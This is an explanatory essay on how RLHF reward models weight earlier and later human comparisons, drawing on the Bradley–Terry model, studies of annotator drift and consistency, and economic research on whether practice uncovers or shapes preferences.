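# Weighting early versus later human judgments when learning values from feedback

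## How comparisons become a reward, and where time enters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, especially large language models, on people's judgments of their outputs. In its most common form, a person reads two answers to the same prompt and says which is better. Developers collect thousands of these choices, use them to fit a statistical model that scores any answer, and train the language model to write answers that score highly. The method suits qualities such as tone or tact, which people recognise more easily than they can define.

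An annotator is a person who judges outputs, and a comparison is a judgment that one of two outputs is better. The designer is the person or organisation that writes the instructions, chooses the annotators and trains the model. The reward model is the model that turns comparisons into scores.

Drift is any systematic change over time in how an annotator judges, whatever its cause. An ordinary reward model gives each answer a single score with no date attached, so the designer has to decide, deliberately or by default, how much the earlier and later comparisons contribute to that score. That decision depends on how consistent the annotator is, meaning how often they make the same judgment when shown the same comparison, and on whether the judgment expresses the annotator's own standard or the designer's. The two are easy to confuse, but an annotator may well grow more consistent while moving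 away from the view they started with.

### From choices to scores

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out the procedure that later work used as a template. The OpenAI team hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine outputs for each prompt, then split each ranking into pairs. The reward model was a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. The contractors often disagreed, with any two making the same choice about 73% of the time. No set of scores can match every comparison in data like these, so the reward model has to treat each comparison as probabilistic.

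The usual process is the Bradley–Terry model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, starts from its oldest form, in which every item has a positive strength and A beats B with a probability equal to A's share of their combined strength. Writing each strength as the exponential of a reward r gives the form that reward models use:

P(A≻B) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(r_A − r_B)))

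The left side is the probability that the annotator prefers output A to output B. On the right, r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two outputs, and β controls how noisy the annotator's choices are. With β = 1, equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Raising β makes choices less random. A difference of 1 gives 55% at β = 0.2 and 95% at β = 3, while at β = 0 the probability is 50% whatever the rewards. As long as β is positive, changing it can move the probability closer to 50% or further away but never to the other side, so this kind of noise can weaken a preference but not reverse it.

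Many presentations leave β out, and for a single fixed β they lose nothing by it. Only the product β(r_A − r_B) enters the formula, so doubling β and halving all rewards leaves every probability where it was. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, make the same point from the other side: multiplying the rewards by a positive constant only changes how random the choices look, and does not alter which behaviour ranks higher. (In the formulas of Ouyang and colleagues the letter β stands for something else, the strength of a penalty in the last stage of training.)

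The level of the rewards is also arbitrary, because adding 5 to every score changes none of the predictions. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, stress that pairwise data identify only differences in reward.

The meaning of the randomness is less settled. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) presents the formula as describing how a noisy or unreliable annotator with a stable utility produces answers. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that common practice learns the score and discards the variation in people's evaluations, even though some prompts are much harder to judge than others. It suggests adding a variance term that the model would learn. A single β for all prompts and dates is a convenient assumption. Some models instead let β rise as an annotator gains practice,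 then derive each judgment's influence from the resulting β.

### The weight of a judgment

To fit the reward model, the designer looks for the rewards that make the observed choices most probable. For comparisons made at times t, the quantity to maximise is the weighted log-likelihood

Σ w_t log P_t

where P_t is the probability that the model assigns to the choice the annotator actually made at time t, and w_t is the weight of that judgment. In the standard version, which Liu and colleagues write out, each of the n comparisons has the same weight, 1/n. Only the ratios between weights matter, since multiplying all of them by a constant leaves the best-fitting rewards unchanged. A weight of 3 has the same effect as copying the comparison into the data three times, and a weight of 0 the same effect as deleting it.

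Designers can have good reasons, unrelated to time, to weight comparisons unequally. A prompt with nine ranked outputs yields 36 pairs and a prompt with four yields 6, so without a correction the first would count six times as much as the second. Ouyang and colleagues divided each prompt's contribution by its number of pairs. They had found that the reward model overfitted when they shuffled all the pairs together as if they were unrelated.

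When every comparison has the same weight, periods with more comparisons have more influence on the learned reward. If an annotator makes 100 comparisons in the first month and 900 afterwards, the later period has nine times the influence of the first. A designer who wants the two periods to have equal influence has to weight each early comparison nine times as heavily as each later one.

### Three meanings of "early"

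The subscript t can measure time over different periods. A comparison may come early in a session, early in an annotator's months of work, or early in the project, before the designer revised the rubric (the written criteria for what counts as better).

Within a session, a person's attention and pace can shift in a matter of minutes, and one pair can influence the judgment of the next. Lambert gives the example that preferences may shift when a person labels many examples in sequence, which reward modelling leaves out because it treats the examples as independent. The formula above depends on this assumption, because adding up the log-probabilities of separate comparisons is valid only if one choice does not affect another once the rewards are known.

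Over months, annotators learn what the outputs typically look like and which faults recur. What they care about may also change. One of the field's open questions that Lambert lists is how repetitive labelling affects a person's preferences.

Project time is different because the question can change while the person answering it stays the same. Ouyang and colleagues report that their instructions changed during the project as they gave feedback and better understood what they wanted to measure. They initially asked annotators whether an output was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation. They also told annotators to prioritize helpfulness to the user when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. An annotator who followed both sets of instructions would have reversed some of their choices without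 changing their mind.

A single comparison can also be late on one clock and early on another. If an annotator joins in a project's fifth month, their first comparison is late by the calendar but early in their experience. A rule that favours recent data would give it more weight, while a rule that discounts beginners' judgments would give it less.

The outputs also change over time, along with the judges. Developers prefer comparisons of answers from the model they are currently training, and Ouyang and colleagues describe a loop in which annotators compare outputs from the latest version, the team trains on the results, and the process repeats. Later comparisons may involve better answers, or answers with different faults. A shift in an annotator's choices is therefore evidence of drift only after accounting for changes in the answers being compared.

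Designers already weight comparisons by time, though they usually don't describe it that way. Lambert outlines a typical contract for comparison data in which a supplier delivers weekly batches over six weeks. The first weeks are for calibration, and the buyer expects to discard a larger share of the early batches because of quality problems. In the weighted likelihood, that policy sets w_t to 0 for the discarded comparisons and to 1 for the rest. Dropping everything that annotators labelled under an old rubric likewise gives comparisons from earlier in the project a weight of 0.

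Such deletions can be sound when the annotator made a mistake by any standard, such as misreading the instructions or clicking the wrong button while learning the interface. But according to Lambert, the buyer also narrows down the goals of the collection during the opening weeks of a contract. Some early labels may therefore fail a quality check only because the standard changed after the annotator had answered.

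### One annotator, five sets of weights

Suppose an annotator compares frank answers with soothing ones, written in reply to people who ask for an opinion of their work. The annotator prefers the frank answer 70% of the time in the first half of the comparisons and 30% of the time in the second half. Let β = 1, and assume for simplicity that all frank answers share one reward and all soothing answers share another. The reward model then only has to estimate the difference, d = r_frank − r_soothing.

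If s is the weighted share of comparisons that favour the frank answer, the weighted log-likelihood is proportional to

s log P + (1 − s) log(1 − P), with P = 1/(1 + exp(−d))

This expression is largest when P equals s, which gives d = ln(s/(1 − s)). When later judgments count three times as much as early ones, s = (1 × 70% + 3 × 30%)/4 = 40%, and d = ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.405.

| Weight of early to later judgments | Weighted share for frank | Reward difference d |
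|---|---|---|
| 1 to 0 (later ones dropped) | 70% | +0.847 |
| 3 to 1 | 60% | +0.405 |
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 to 3 | 40% | −0.405 |
| 0 to 1 (early ones dropped) | 30% | −0.847 |

The comparisons are the same in every row, so the weights alone determine the sign of the difference. The middle row isn't a safe neutral choice either, because a difference of 0 describes someone who is indifferent between frankness and comfort, and this annotator had a preference in both halves.

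Small differences in reward can have large effects on the finished system. In the last stage of training, as Liu and colleagues describe it, the developer maximises the expected reward minus a penalty, of strength τ, for moving away from the language model's earlier behaviour. The exact solution multiplies the odds of the frank answer over the soothing one by exp(d/τ), where d is the frank answer's reward minus the soothing answer's. If a model starts out giving the two answers equally often and τ is, for illustration, 0.1, the trained model gives the frank answer about 2% of the time when d = −0.405 and about 98% when d = +0.405. Real training only approximates this solution, but the sign of d determines which answer becomes more common.

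The annotator's record has at least two plausible explanations. The first is that the annotator was inexperienced at the start. If so, the early errors must have been systematic, such as mistaking bluntness for accuracy, because the annotator chose frank answers in 70% of early comparisons, and random noise in the Bradley–Terry model can pull a real preference for soothing answers only as far as 50%. With experience, the annotator learned to notice when a blunt answer was also careless. The later comparisons then show what the annotator would have chosen from the start with better judgment of the material, so they deserve more weight.

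On the second explanation, the annotator started with the considered view that people who ask for an opinion should get an honest one, and rubric training then moved the annotator's answers toward the designer's preference for comfort. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed that instruction can have this kind of effect in a simple delivery game. They taught participants the game's point values, then trained some to compare routes by the points collected along the way and others by how far each route fell short of the best possible play. Each group had only ten participants, but both trained groups moved measurably toward the rule they had learned, compared with a group that had learned neither. The point values stayed fixed, so the training changed how people turned those values into choices. In ordinary annotation, nobody knows the annotator's values independently, and Lambert leaves open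 whether professional annotators follow their instructions or their own convictions. If this annotator was following instructions by the second half, the early comparisons reflect the annotator's own view better than the later ones, which mostly reflect the designer's.

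## How much annotators' judgments change over a session and over months

Researchers who have followed real annotators mostly find much smaller changes than the example's swing from frank to soothing answers. But nearly all of their measurements come from tasks with a correct answer, such as deciding whether a caption describes a photograph. For comparisons that depend on taste or values, there are only a few small studies and one untested hypothesis.

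### Causes of drift and the traces they should leave

Yin and Chen's *Predicting Crowd Work Quality under Monetary Interventions* (2016) separates causes inside the worker, such as learning and boredom, from working conditions, such as bonuses, feedback and breaks. For people who judge AI outputs, the list also has to include mood, expectations that rise as the model improves, and criteria that annotators form only while judging.

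| Cause | What changes | Expected trace |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the task | The annotator understands the instructions and spots faults sooner | Accuracy rises quickly, then levels off; answers come faster |
| Fatigue or boredom | Attention lapses | Accuracy falls during a session and recovers after a break |
| Mood or strain | Some kinds of answer become more appealing | Choices shift in one direction, mainly on certain topics, perhaps among many annotators at once |
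| Rising expectations | Better outputs raise the bar | The same output gets a lower score later |
| Criteria that form while judging | The annotator notices a quality they had not considered | Choices change on pairs that differ in that quality, and stay changed |
| Pay and acceptance rules | The annotator puts in more or less effort | Accuracy changes when the rule changes |

Accuracy in this table means reliability, the probability that an annotator's answer matches a reference answer, whoever set it. An annotator who has adopted new criteria may disagree with the designer's reference answers as often as one who is tired, so a fall in reliability isn't enough to establish its cause.

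Rising expectations affect ratings more directly than comparisons. An annotator who becomes stricter about everything by the same amount gives lower ratings but makes the same comparisons, because comparisons depend only on differences in reward. Comparisons change only if the annotator changes how much they value some qualities relative to others, such as by giving less credit for effort and more for results.

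Pay can also affect how the quality of workers' answers changes over time. Yin and Chen collected three datasets from crowd workers who solved word puzzles, classified images or looked for typos, with bonuses on some tasks. Statistical models that accounted for the bonuses almost always predicted the quality of the next answer better than two models that used only the worker's past performance. A researcher who ignored the pay schedule could mistake its effects for learning or boredom.

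### Months of work on factual tasks

The largest study of long-term change, *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2017), used data from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do short tasks for pay. It analysed three datasets of work on photographs. In the first, 2,674 workers wrote about 5.4 million descriptions of parts of images over nine months. In the second, 2,179 workers wrote about 830,000 question-and-answer pairs about images over three months. In the third, 3,913 workers cast more than two million votes over three months on whether such pairs fitted their images.

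The researchers counted a description or an answer as correct if a majority of other workers judged it true, and a vote as correct if it agreed with the majority. They then followed each worker who had completed at least 100 tasks, from first task to last.

| Task | Workers followed | Accuracy at start | Accuracy at end | Average change per worker, up or down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image descriptions | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% | 3.3 points |
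| Questions and answers | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% | 3.1 points |
| Verification votes | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% | 3.1 points |

The group averages moved by about one point. Individual workers moved by about three, with some of the rises and falls cancelling out.

Workers became about 25% faster at verification, and their writing became more repetitive. The share of distinct two-word sequences fell from 82.4% to 78.4% in the descriptions and from 60.7% to 54.0% in the questions. About 7% of description writers and 2% of question writers resorted to stock phrases that suited almost any image. The majority still judged those phrases true, so the accuracy figures did not reflect the change.

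A worker's early accuracy also predicted their later accuracy. Hata and colleagues studied people who had completed at least 200 question-writing tasks, and used each person's average accuracy on the first five tasks to predict their accuracy on the last tenth. The predictions were off by 3.4 percentage points on average, compared with 6.9 when everyone was given the same prediction. Each task required seven questions and answers for each of two images, so five tasks provided about 70 question-answer pairs. Many workers improved briefly over the first few tasks, and a curve that allowed for this cut the error to 1.4 points when it used the first 200 tasks. For workers who stopped soon after 200 tasks, though, those tasks overlap with the last tenth.

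Workers' accuracy might have stayed steady only because they had learned how much effort the employer required. To test this, the researchers randomly assigned 1,134 workers to different acceptance rules. Each task contained 58 yes-or-no judgments about image descriptions, including three gold items, test items whose answers the designer had fixed in advance. The researchers rated each worker on the last 30 gold items and accepted work from some workers only if their rating reached 96%, and from others if it reached 70%. Some workers could see their rating and the threshold, while others learned only whether each task had passed.

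The rule made no significant difference to accuracy. Average ratings lay between 93.3% and 95.2% in all four conditions, and people who knew that 70% was enough still averaged 93.6%. The rule did affect who stayed. Of the 267 workers who could see the 96% threshold they faced, 200 stopped after their rating fell below it. Under the visible 70% threshold, almost everyone continued after their rating dipped.

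Departures like these can make a workforce appear to be learning. Suppose 50 of 100 workers are right 98% of the time and the other 50 are right 90% of the time, for an average of 94%. If 40 of the less accurate workers leave, the average rises to about 97% although nobody has improved. Screening by the designer can have the same effect. Measuring drift therefore requires following the same people over time, as Hata and colleagues did.

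Their findings carry over only partly to comparisons of AI outputs. Two of the three datasets consist of writing, so only the verification votes resemble an annotator's judgments. The tasks were also largely factual, which made the majority vote a good standard. When the researchers checked 1,000 items themselves, they agreed with the majority on 98.2%. Six months later, three new workers voted on each of 15,000 items, and the new majority matched the old one 99.3% of the time. The majority is a weaker standard for questions of value, such as whether frankness is better than comfort, because a whole workforce could change its mind while each member kept agreeing with the majority as often as before.

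The trends also describe only workers who completed at least 100 tasks. They made up about a quarter of those who wrote descriptions, 6% of those who wrote questions and 5% of those who voted. They produced most of the annotations in each dataset, so their stability matters a great deal to anyone using the data. But workers whose accuracy was slipping may have left before reaching 100 tasks, much as people did in the threshold experiment.

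### Sharp falls within a session

Averages can hide a few annotators who change a great deal. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, looked for such annotators in CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which 2,571 crowd workers each sorted 200 small pictures into ten categories such as cat, ship and truck. The raw data preserve the order of the answers, so the researchers compared each worker's accuracy on the first 100 pictures with their accuracy on the last 100. Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for 18 workers, or 0.7%.

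If every annotator had been 95% accurate throughout (the actual average was 94.9%), chance would have produced about one fall of that size. Harder images don't explain the other cases, because the remaining annotators stayed accurate on the same images. Half of the 18 also passed the dataset's attention checks, which suggests that ordinary quality control can miss a severe decline.

Accuracy fell in different ways. One annotator was nearly perfect for about 120 pictures and then declined sharply. Another dropped to about 15% accuracy around pictures 100 to 120 and then recovered completely. A third improved at the start, stayed nearly perfect for most of the session, declined in the second half and partly recovered. Giving less weight to all judgments late in the session would suit the first annotator but would also discount the second one's good answers after the lapse. The count of 18 leaves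 out smaller declines and doesn't show how many people improved.

Fatigue may affect harder judgments more. Mou and colleagues cite a workshop in which 197 radiologists read mammograms. Specificity, the share of healthy cases that readers correctly clear, was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. They also use a study of 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists, in which the similarity between a trainee's draft and the version reviewed by senior staff fell over the working day and partly recovered around midday, with less recovery towards the end of the week. Mou and colleagues acknowledge that similarity to a reviewed report is not the same as diagnostic accuracy, but the recovery after a break is what would be expected from fatigue. Comparing two long answers probably takes more sustained attention than recognising a truck, so CIFAR-10H may understate how much annotators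 tire when they judge language models.

### Standards that change with the outputs

People's judgments may also change because the outputs they are judging have changed. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) propose that, as an AI agent learns, the people scoring it reward exploration at first and later expect purposeful behaviour. The same move could then earn approval early in a session and disapproval a few minutes later. Their data came from 50 people who scored agents' behaviour while watching them learn three simple games, for five or ten minutes per game.

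The evidence that annotators' expectations rise over a session is indirect. Ji and Chen used an image-recognition model to summarise short stretches of play as numbers, plotted them so that similar stretches lay close together, and coloured each point by the score the person had given. Neighbouring points often had very different scores, though less clearly in the bowling game than in the other two. But the plot doesn't show when each score was given, so the differences could come from rising expectations or from careless or delayed reactions. Two stretches that look alike to an image model may also differ in a way that matters to the viewer. A more direct test would compare scores for similar behaviour early and late in a session to see whether the later ones are lower.

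Ji and Chen's training method offers slightly more support. It compares scores only within runs of ten, which cover about five seconds, because Ji and Chen assume that a person's standard barely changes in that time. When the feedback was good, this method outperformed training on the raw scores. But it also treats near-equal scores as ties and turns each run into 45 pairs, and either step could account for some of the gain.

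People's grading criteria can change even when the outputs don't improve. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed nine practitioners who build products with language models. Most of them graded the outputs of a system that picks out named entities, such as people and companies, from tweets. The researchers saw "criteria drift", in which people need criteria to grade outputs, but grading also shows them what their criteria should be. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they met a new kind of bad output, and also reinterpreted criteria they already had. A sixth said "I think it's hard to know until you see it" when unsure how the system should treat hashtags.

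Two participants at first rejected any output that included an entity other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. Their standard had relaxed towards what the model usually produced, whereas Ji and Chen expect standards to rise as an agent improves. If both effects are real, an annotator's standard depends partly on which outputs they have seen, so two people with the same values could apply different standards after seeing different outputs.

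One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they did not consider bad, to stay consistent with their earlier grades. A consistency check would have counted these two grades in the participant's favour, even though they no longer expressed the participant's view.

Shankar and colleagues did not measure how many grades changed, and their participants, unlike paid annotators, could write their own criteria. They could also revise earlier grades. Annotators often can't do this once they have submitted a batch of comparisons, so judgments made under abandoned criteria remain in the training data. The newer criteria aren't necessarily better. Accepting most proper nouns instead of all of them could reflect a better understanding of the task, or the participants may have got used to the model's mistakes.

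### Strain as a possible cause

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that working conditions could push many annotators in the same direction. They hypothesize that people under sustained psychological strain come to prefer answers that validate the user immediately and unconditionally. If so, strain could also explain the shift in the earlier example. The paper sets out a mechanism, five predictions and a plan for an audit, but contains no data from annotators.

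The mechanism is simple. Let p₀ be the probability that annotators choose the more validating answer in the absence of strain. If a share f of the comparisons comes from annotators under strain, and strain raises that probability by δ, the overall probability is

p₀ + fδ

With f = 20% and δ = 15 percentage points, a preference of 50% becomes 53%. Collecting more comparisons under the same conditions doesn't remove this shift. In the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, the shift corresponds to a reward difference of 0.12. With the penalty strength of 0.1 from the earlier example, an ideally optimised model that would otherwise give the two answers equally often would give the validating one about 77% of the time. The values of f and δ are illustrative, so the calculation shows that training could amplify a small bias, but not that the bias exists.

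Shared conditions would also make the bias harder to measure. In another of the paper's illustrations, 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between judgments within each group. They provide about as much information as 48 independent annotators, so the estimate of the average shift is much less precise, although the shift itself stays the same.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, with little about people who rank model answers. Their audit would check whether annotators' choices drift with time on the task, differ between distressing and neutral topics, and shift among many annotators at once. The hypothesis would lose support if choices stayed stable after controlling for topic, model version and rubric changes.

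Their most direct prediction is that annotators prefer validation more strongly the more distressing content they have seen. Testing this requires records that companies keep private. The proposed pilot study would instead measure emotional style in one open model's outputs at three stages of its training. It could show whether the measurements work, but not whether strain among annotators caused any difference between the stages.

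### Repeated judgments without a right answer

People contradict themselves even when their preferences are stable, so any estimate of drift needs a baseline for ordinary inconsistency. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants chose which of two answers they would rather receive, then chose again three days later. They favoured the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. When the original preference was slight, they chose the same answer again in 17 of 29 comparisons (59%), compared with 34 of the other 46 (74%).

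Those figures could arise without any drift. Suppose a person has a fixed 80% probability of preferring answer A each time they see the pair. They would choose A both times with probability 0.8² = 64% and B both times with probability 0.2² = 4%, which also gives 68% agreement. Drift would be more plausible if most of the reversals went in the same direction, for example towards shorter answers.

Some ratings of single answers change by larger amounts. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot responses. They found 44 cases in which the same person had given the same response to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart, with a mean difference of 35. One annotator scored a simple reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers attributed 25 of the cases to people having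 no real opinion, and 14 to people constructing a preference on the spot from whatever seemed important.

These 44 cases were selected because their scores differed, so they do not show how often people change their ratings. In a broader count, which included near-identical prompts and responses, scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs (20%). Neither count shows whether scores tended to rise or fall as annotators gained experience.

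Annotators' consistency can still correlate with how strictly they judge. In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings from 0 to 100 for how harmful a prompt is, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of the annotators gave ratings 13 points higher on average. Leaving out the highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Careless answers could explain part of the gap, since random ratings average near the middle of the scale, well below attentive people's ratings of plainly dangerous prompts. Whatever the reason, keeping only the more consistent annotators would also produce a stricter standard of harm.

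Measuring drift in judgments such as preferences between frank and soothing answers would require the same annotators to repeat the same comparisons over several months, with every judgment dated. Ghafouri and colleagues note that the more widely used RLHF datasets lack the repeated items or time information needed to measure it. Hata and colleagues showed that, for factual work on photographs, a worker's first five tasks predict their accuracy much later. It is unknown whether an annotator's first comparisons of frank and soothing answers predict the ones they make months later.

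## Whether practice uncovers preferences or shapes them

Economists and psychologists have long disagreed about whether making the same kind of choice many times helps people discover what they already wanted. Some think the setting in which people practise changes what they want, or at least what they say they want. Either explanation could account for an annotator whose comparisons become more stable over several months. Most experiments on this question used gambles, unpleasant noises or foul-tasting drinks, so their results apply to annotators only as far as their working conditions resemble those in the experiments.

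### Plott's hypothesis and its advice about early choices

The economist Charles Plott set out the discovered preference hypothesis in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). Experiments had found many choices that violated rational choice theory, and Plott wanted to explain them without giving up the assumption that people have coherent preferences. Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, summarises Plott's account as saying that people facing an unfamiliar task are open to various biases, but with enough incentive and experience they arrive at "considered choices" that reflect stable underlying preferences.

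Under Plott's hypothesis, people discover their preferences only if they have practice, feedback on the results of their choices and a reason to care about those results. *Are ‘True’ Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?* (Tufano, 2008) quotes him as writing that people "acquire an understanding of what they want through a process of reflection and practice", and *Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2019) notes that he expected feedback to help. When these conditions are missing, the hypothesis gives no reason to trust a person's later choices more than their earlier ones.

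Where they hold, a designer should give early comparisons less weight. How much less depends on beginners' errors, which Tufano points out may cancel out or skew in one direction.

Suppose an annotator prefers soothing answers by a constant reward difference of 1, while practice raises β from 0.2 to 3. The annotator would choose the soothing answer in 55% of early comparisons and 95% of later ones. Chance would produce a majority for frank answers in about one in seven batches of 100 early comparisons, but practically never in a batch of 100 later ones. The early comparisons are weak evidence, but on average they favor the answers the annotator prefers, so they should get a small weight rather than none.

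Systematic errors are worse than random ones. If beginners tend to mistake bluntness for accuracy, collecting more of their early comparisons makes the designer more confident in the wrong answer, and the best weight for those comparisons may be zero. The hypothesis can explain the annotator who went from choosing frank answers 70% of the time to 30% only if the early errors were systematic in this way.

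In a comment on Plott's chapter, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman objected that Plott treated rational choices as needing no explanation and used psychology only to explain errors. Sugden reports that Kahneman compared this to studying vision by explaining illusions but not accurate perception. People overestimate distances in fog because they use blur to judge distance, and such cues also help them judge distances correctly. An annotator may likewise take a confident tone as a sign of competence. This habit would produce good judgments of some answers and bad judgments of others, in the fiftieth week as well as the first, so sorting the comparisons by date would not separate the good judgments from the bad.

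Sugden took up the objection with Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They criticise economists who treat irregular choices as mistakes and then try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen with correct reasoning. In their view, this assumes a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. A designer who discounts early comparisons as beginners' errors makes a milder version of the same assumption, that the person had a settled preference from the start and the errors obscured it.

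### Evidence that practice helps

The clearest support for Plott comes from experiments that give everyone the same kind of practice but vary the feedback. In one, 62 participants chose repeatedly between gambles, and only some saw the outcome of each gamble right after choosing it. The experimenter estimated how much weight participants gave to probabilities. In expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, a 10% chance counts exactly twice as much as a 5% chance, but people usually depart from this proportional weighting. The participants who saw the outcomes moved significantly towards it, and those who only practised did not. Delaney and colleagues cite a similar result for the Allais paradox, a set of gambles in which many people's choices contradict expected utility theory. Repetition reduced the contradictions only when people received feedback.

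These results fit the hypothesis well, but the participants may have learned about gambles rather than about themselves. Watching gambles play out teaches people what a 10% chance is like. Delaney and colleagues distinguish this learning about objective circumstances from learning about one's own tastes. The benchmark also came from expected utility theory, so moving towards linear weighting counts as progress only for someone who already accepts that theory. The effect isn't universal, either. Sugden recalls that he, Robin Cubitt, Graham Loomes and Chris Starmer tested the hypothesis in the late 1990s and early 2000s, and found that violations of expected utility theory often survived repeated experience with real money at stake.

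Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) took a middle position in *Constructing Stable Preferences*. They proposed that people construct preferences on the spot when a type of product is new to them, and develop stable ones as they gain experience. Their three studies examined what kind of experience makes preferences stable.

The first experiment used harsh noises resembling an emergency broadcast signal, which nobody had a prior taste for. Each noise had a loudness, a length and a number of points that the listener earned towards payment. Each of the 84 students began with 20 trials in one of four groups. One group only read descriptions of the noises, and another read the descriptions and heard the noises. A third chose between pairs in which one noise was clearly better, and a fourth chose between pairs that required a trade-off, such as more points for a louder noise. Everyone then made 45 comparisons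 among ten new noises, hearing the one they picked each time, and finally rated all ten.

Hoeffler and Ariely counted a violation whenever someone picked a noise they later rated below the alternative. In the group that had heard the noises without choosing, violations fell from 35% of the first nine comparisons to 21% of the last nine. Hoeffler and Ariely conclude that real trade-offs stabilise preferences fastest, although the total number of violations did not differ significantly in their planned comparisons between groups. Confidence followed a different pattern, as people who had started with easy choices expressed stronger preferences than those who had started with hard ones, apparently because they had never noticed how difficult the trade-offs were. An annotator's certainty is therefore a poor guide to how settled their judgment is, especially if they trained on easy pairs.

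In the second study, 182 students saw two products in each of five categories, such as bicycles and televisions. Half chose between the two and half only read about them. All then stated how much each feature mattered and gave a margin around that figure. Those who had chosen gave somewhat narrower margins, with a reported p-value of 0.055. The published test statistics imply that the test was one-sided, and the usual two-sided test would give about 0.11. Hoeffler and Ariely also asked the students to answer for the average student rather than for themselves, so the result is weak evidence on whether choosing settles a person's own preferences.

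The third study comes closest to annotation. Thirty-nine students made 12 choices, each among three microwave ovens described by price, capacity and power, and then rated all six ovens used in the study. They grew faster and more confident, and the share of choices that contradicted their final ratings fell from 60% in the first half to 49% in the second. Random choices among three differently rated ovens would contradict the ratings about 67% of the time, so the students started out barely better than chance.

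The students in the third study never used the ovens, so their choices became more consistent without the outcome feedback that Plott's hypothesis requires. This suggests that practice alone can make choices more orderly. Comparing choices with the final ratings also favours later choices. If a person's taste drifted at random during the session, their last choices would still tend to match the final ratings better than their first ones, because they were made closer in time to those ratings. A fall in violations therefore can't show that the final ratings express what the person wanted at the beginning.

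### Goods that people never try again, or never try at all

Even if people do have preferences to discover, they may stop looking too soon. Delaney and colleagues start from the premise that trying something new means giving up something already known to be good. People will therefore try whatever looks promising and skip the rest. They correct their opinion of a good that disappoints them, but they never buy a good they underrate, so they never discover that mistake.

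Suppose bread is worth 65 points to someone, and two unfamiliar fruits are each worth 70. The person guesses 80 for the first fruit and 55 for the second. They try the first and correct their guess to 70, but they leave the second alone because bread seems better. Their guesses for the fruits were too low by 2.5 points on average and are now too low by 7.5, although the person has learned something and made no error of reasoning.

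The researchers tested the idea with 646 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. In each of 10 or 20 rounds, participants had a small budget to spend on bread and whichever of ten invented fruits happened to be available. Bread was always worth 65 points and each fruit between 50 and 80, and the points converted to cash. Participants began with guesses of the fruits' values that could be wrong by up to 25 points, or up to 49 in a noisier version. Buying one unit of a fruit replaced the guess with its true value.

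Participants often reversed their choices early on. The researchers expected this from an earlier theoretical paper with the same title, *Preference Discovery* (2017). Reversals became rarer over time. Among people who played 20 rounds, 75% bought nothing new in the last five, but only 58% had by then tried every fruit better than bread. Their opinions of the goods were accurate on average at the start but about 2 points too low by the end. For goods they had never tried, the average error was 15 points.

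Delaney and colleagues conclude that stable choices don't prove that people know their preferences, because "if you stop trying new things, you stop learning". A researcher who saw only the last five rounds would think most of these participants knew exactly what they liked. The losses were modest, however. In round 20, participants earned about 95% of what they could have with full knowledge. The researchers expect more serious losses when choices are large and rare, such as choosing a house or a job.

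The researchers assigned each fruit's value, so the experiment can show what incomplete discovery looks like but not whether people have fixed values of their own to discover. Even if Plott is right that practice uncovers preferences, the experiment gives an exception to the advice to trust later choices, because those choices are better informed only about the options a person kept trying, not the ones they gave up on.

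Annotators can't refuse the pairs they receive, but something similar could happen to them. An annotator who decides in the first week that long answers are padding may skim them from then on and never notice the good ones. Training could add to the effect by giving the annotator fewer chances to reconsider. If early comparisons favour soothing answers and the developer trains on them, the next version of the model will give fewer frank answers.

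### Testing discovery against shaping in repeated markets

The rival explanation is that practice shapes preferences. On this view, people often begin with only a vague idea of what something is worth to them, so they rely on cues around them, such as the price others have just paid. Their choices then become steadier because they have repeatedly absorbed the same cue.

The two accounts are hard to tell apart because they often predict the same improvement. For example, people ask for more money to give something up than they would pay to get it, a well-known anomaly that tends to shrink in repeated auctions. People may be discovering a single true value, or they may be drifting towards the market price. Many of these experiments used second-price auctions. When people bid to buy, the second-highest bid sets the price, so drifting towards it means bidding more. When they offer to sell, the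 second-lowest asking price sets it, so drifting towards it means asking for less. Drift would therefore narrow the gap even if nobody discovered anything.

Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, found a way to separate shaping from other causes by using auctions in which the middle bid set the price. Suppose five people bid £2, £3, £4, £6 and £9, so the price is £4. If each then moves halfway towards the price, the new bids are £3, £3.50, £4, £5 and £6.50, and the price is still £4. Shaping alone pulls the other bids towards the price but doesn't move the middle one, so a change in the price must have some other cause.

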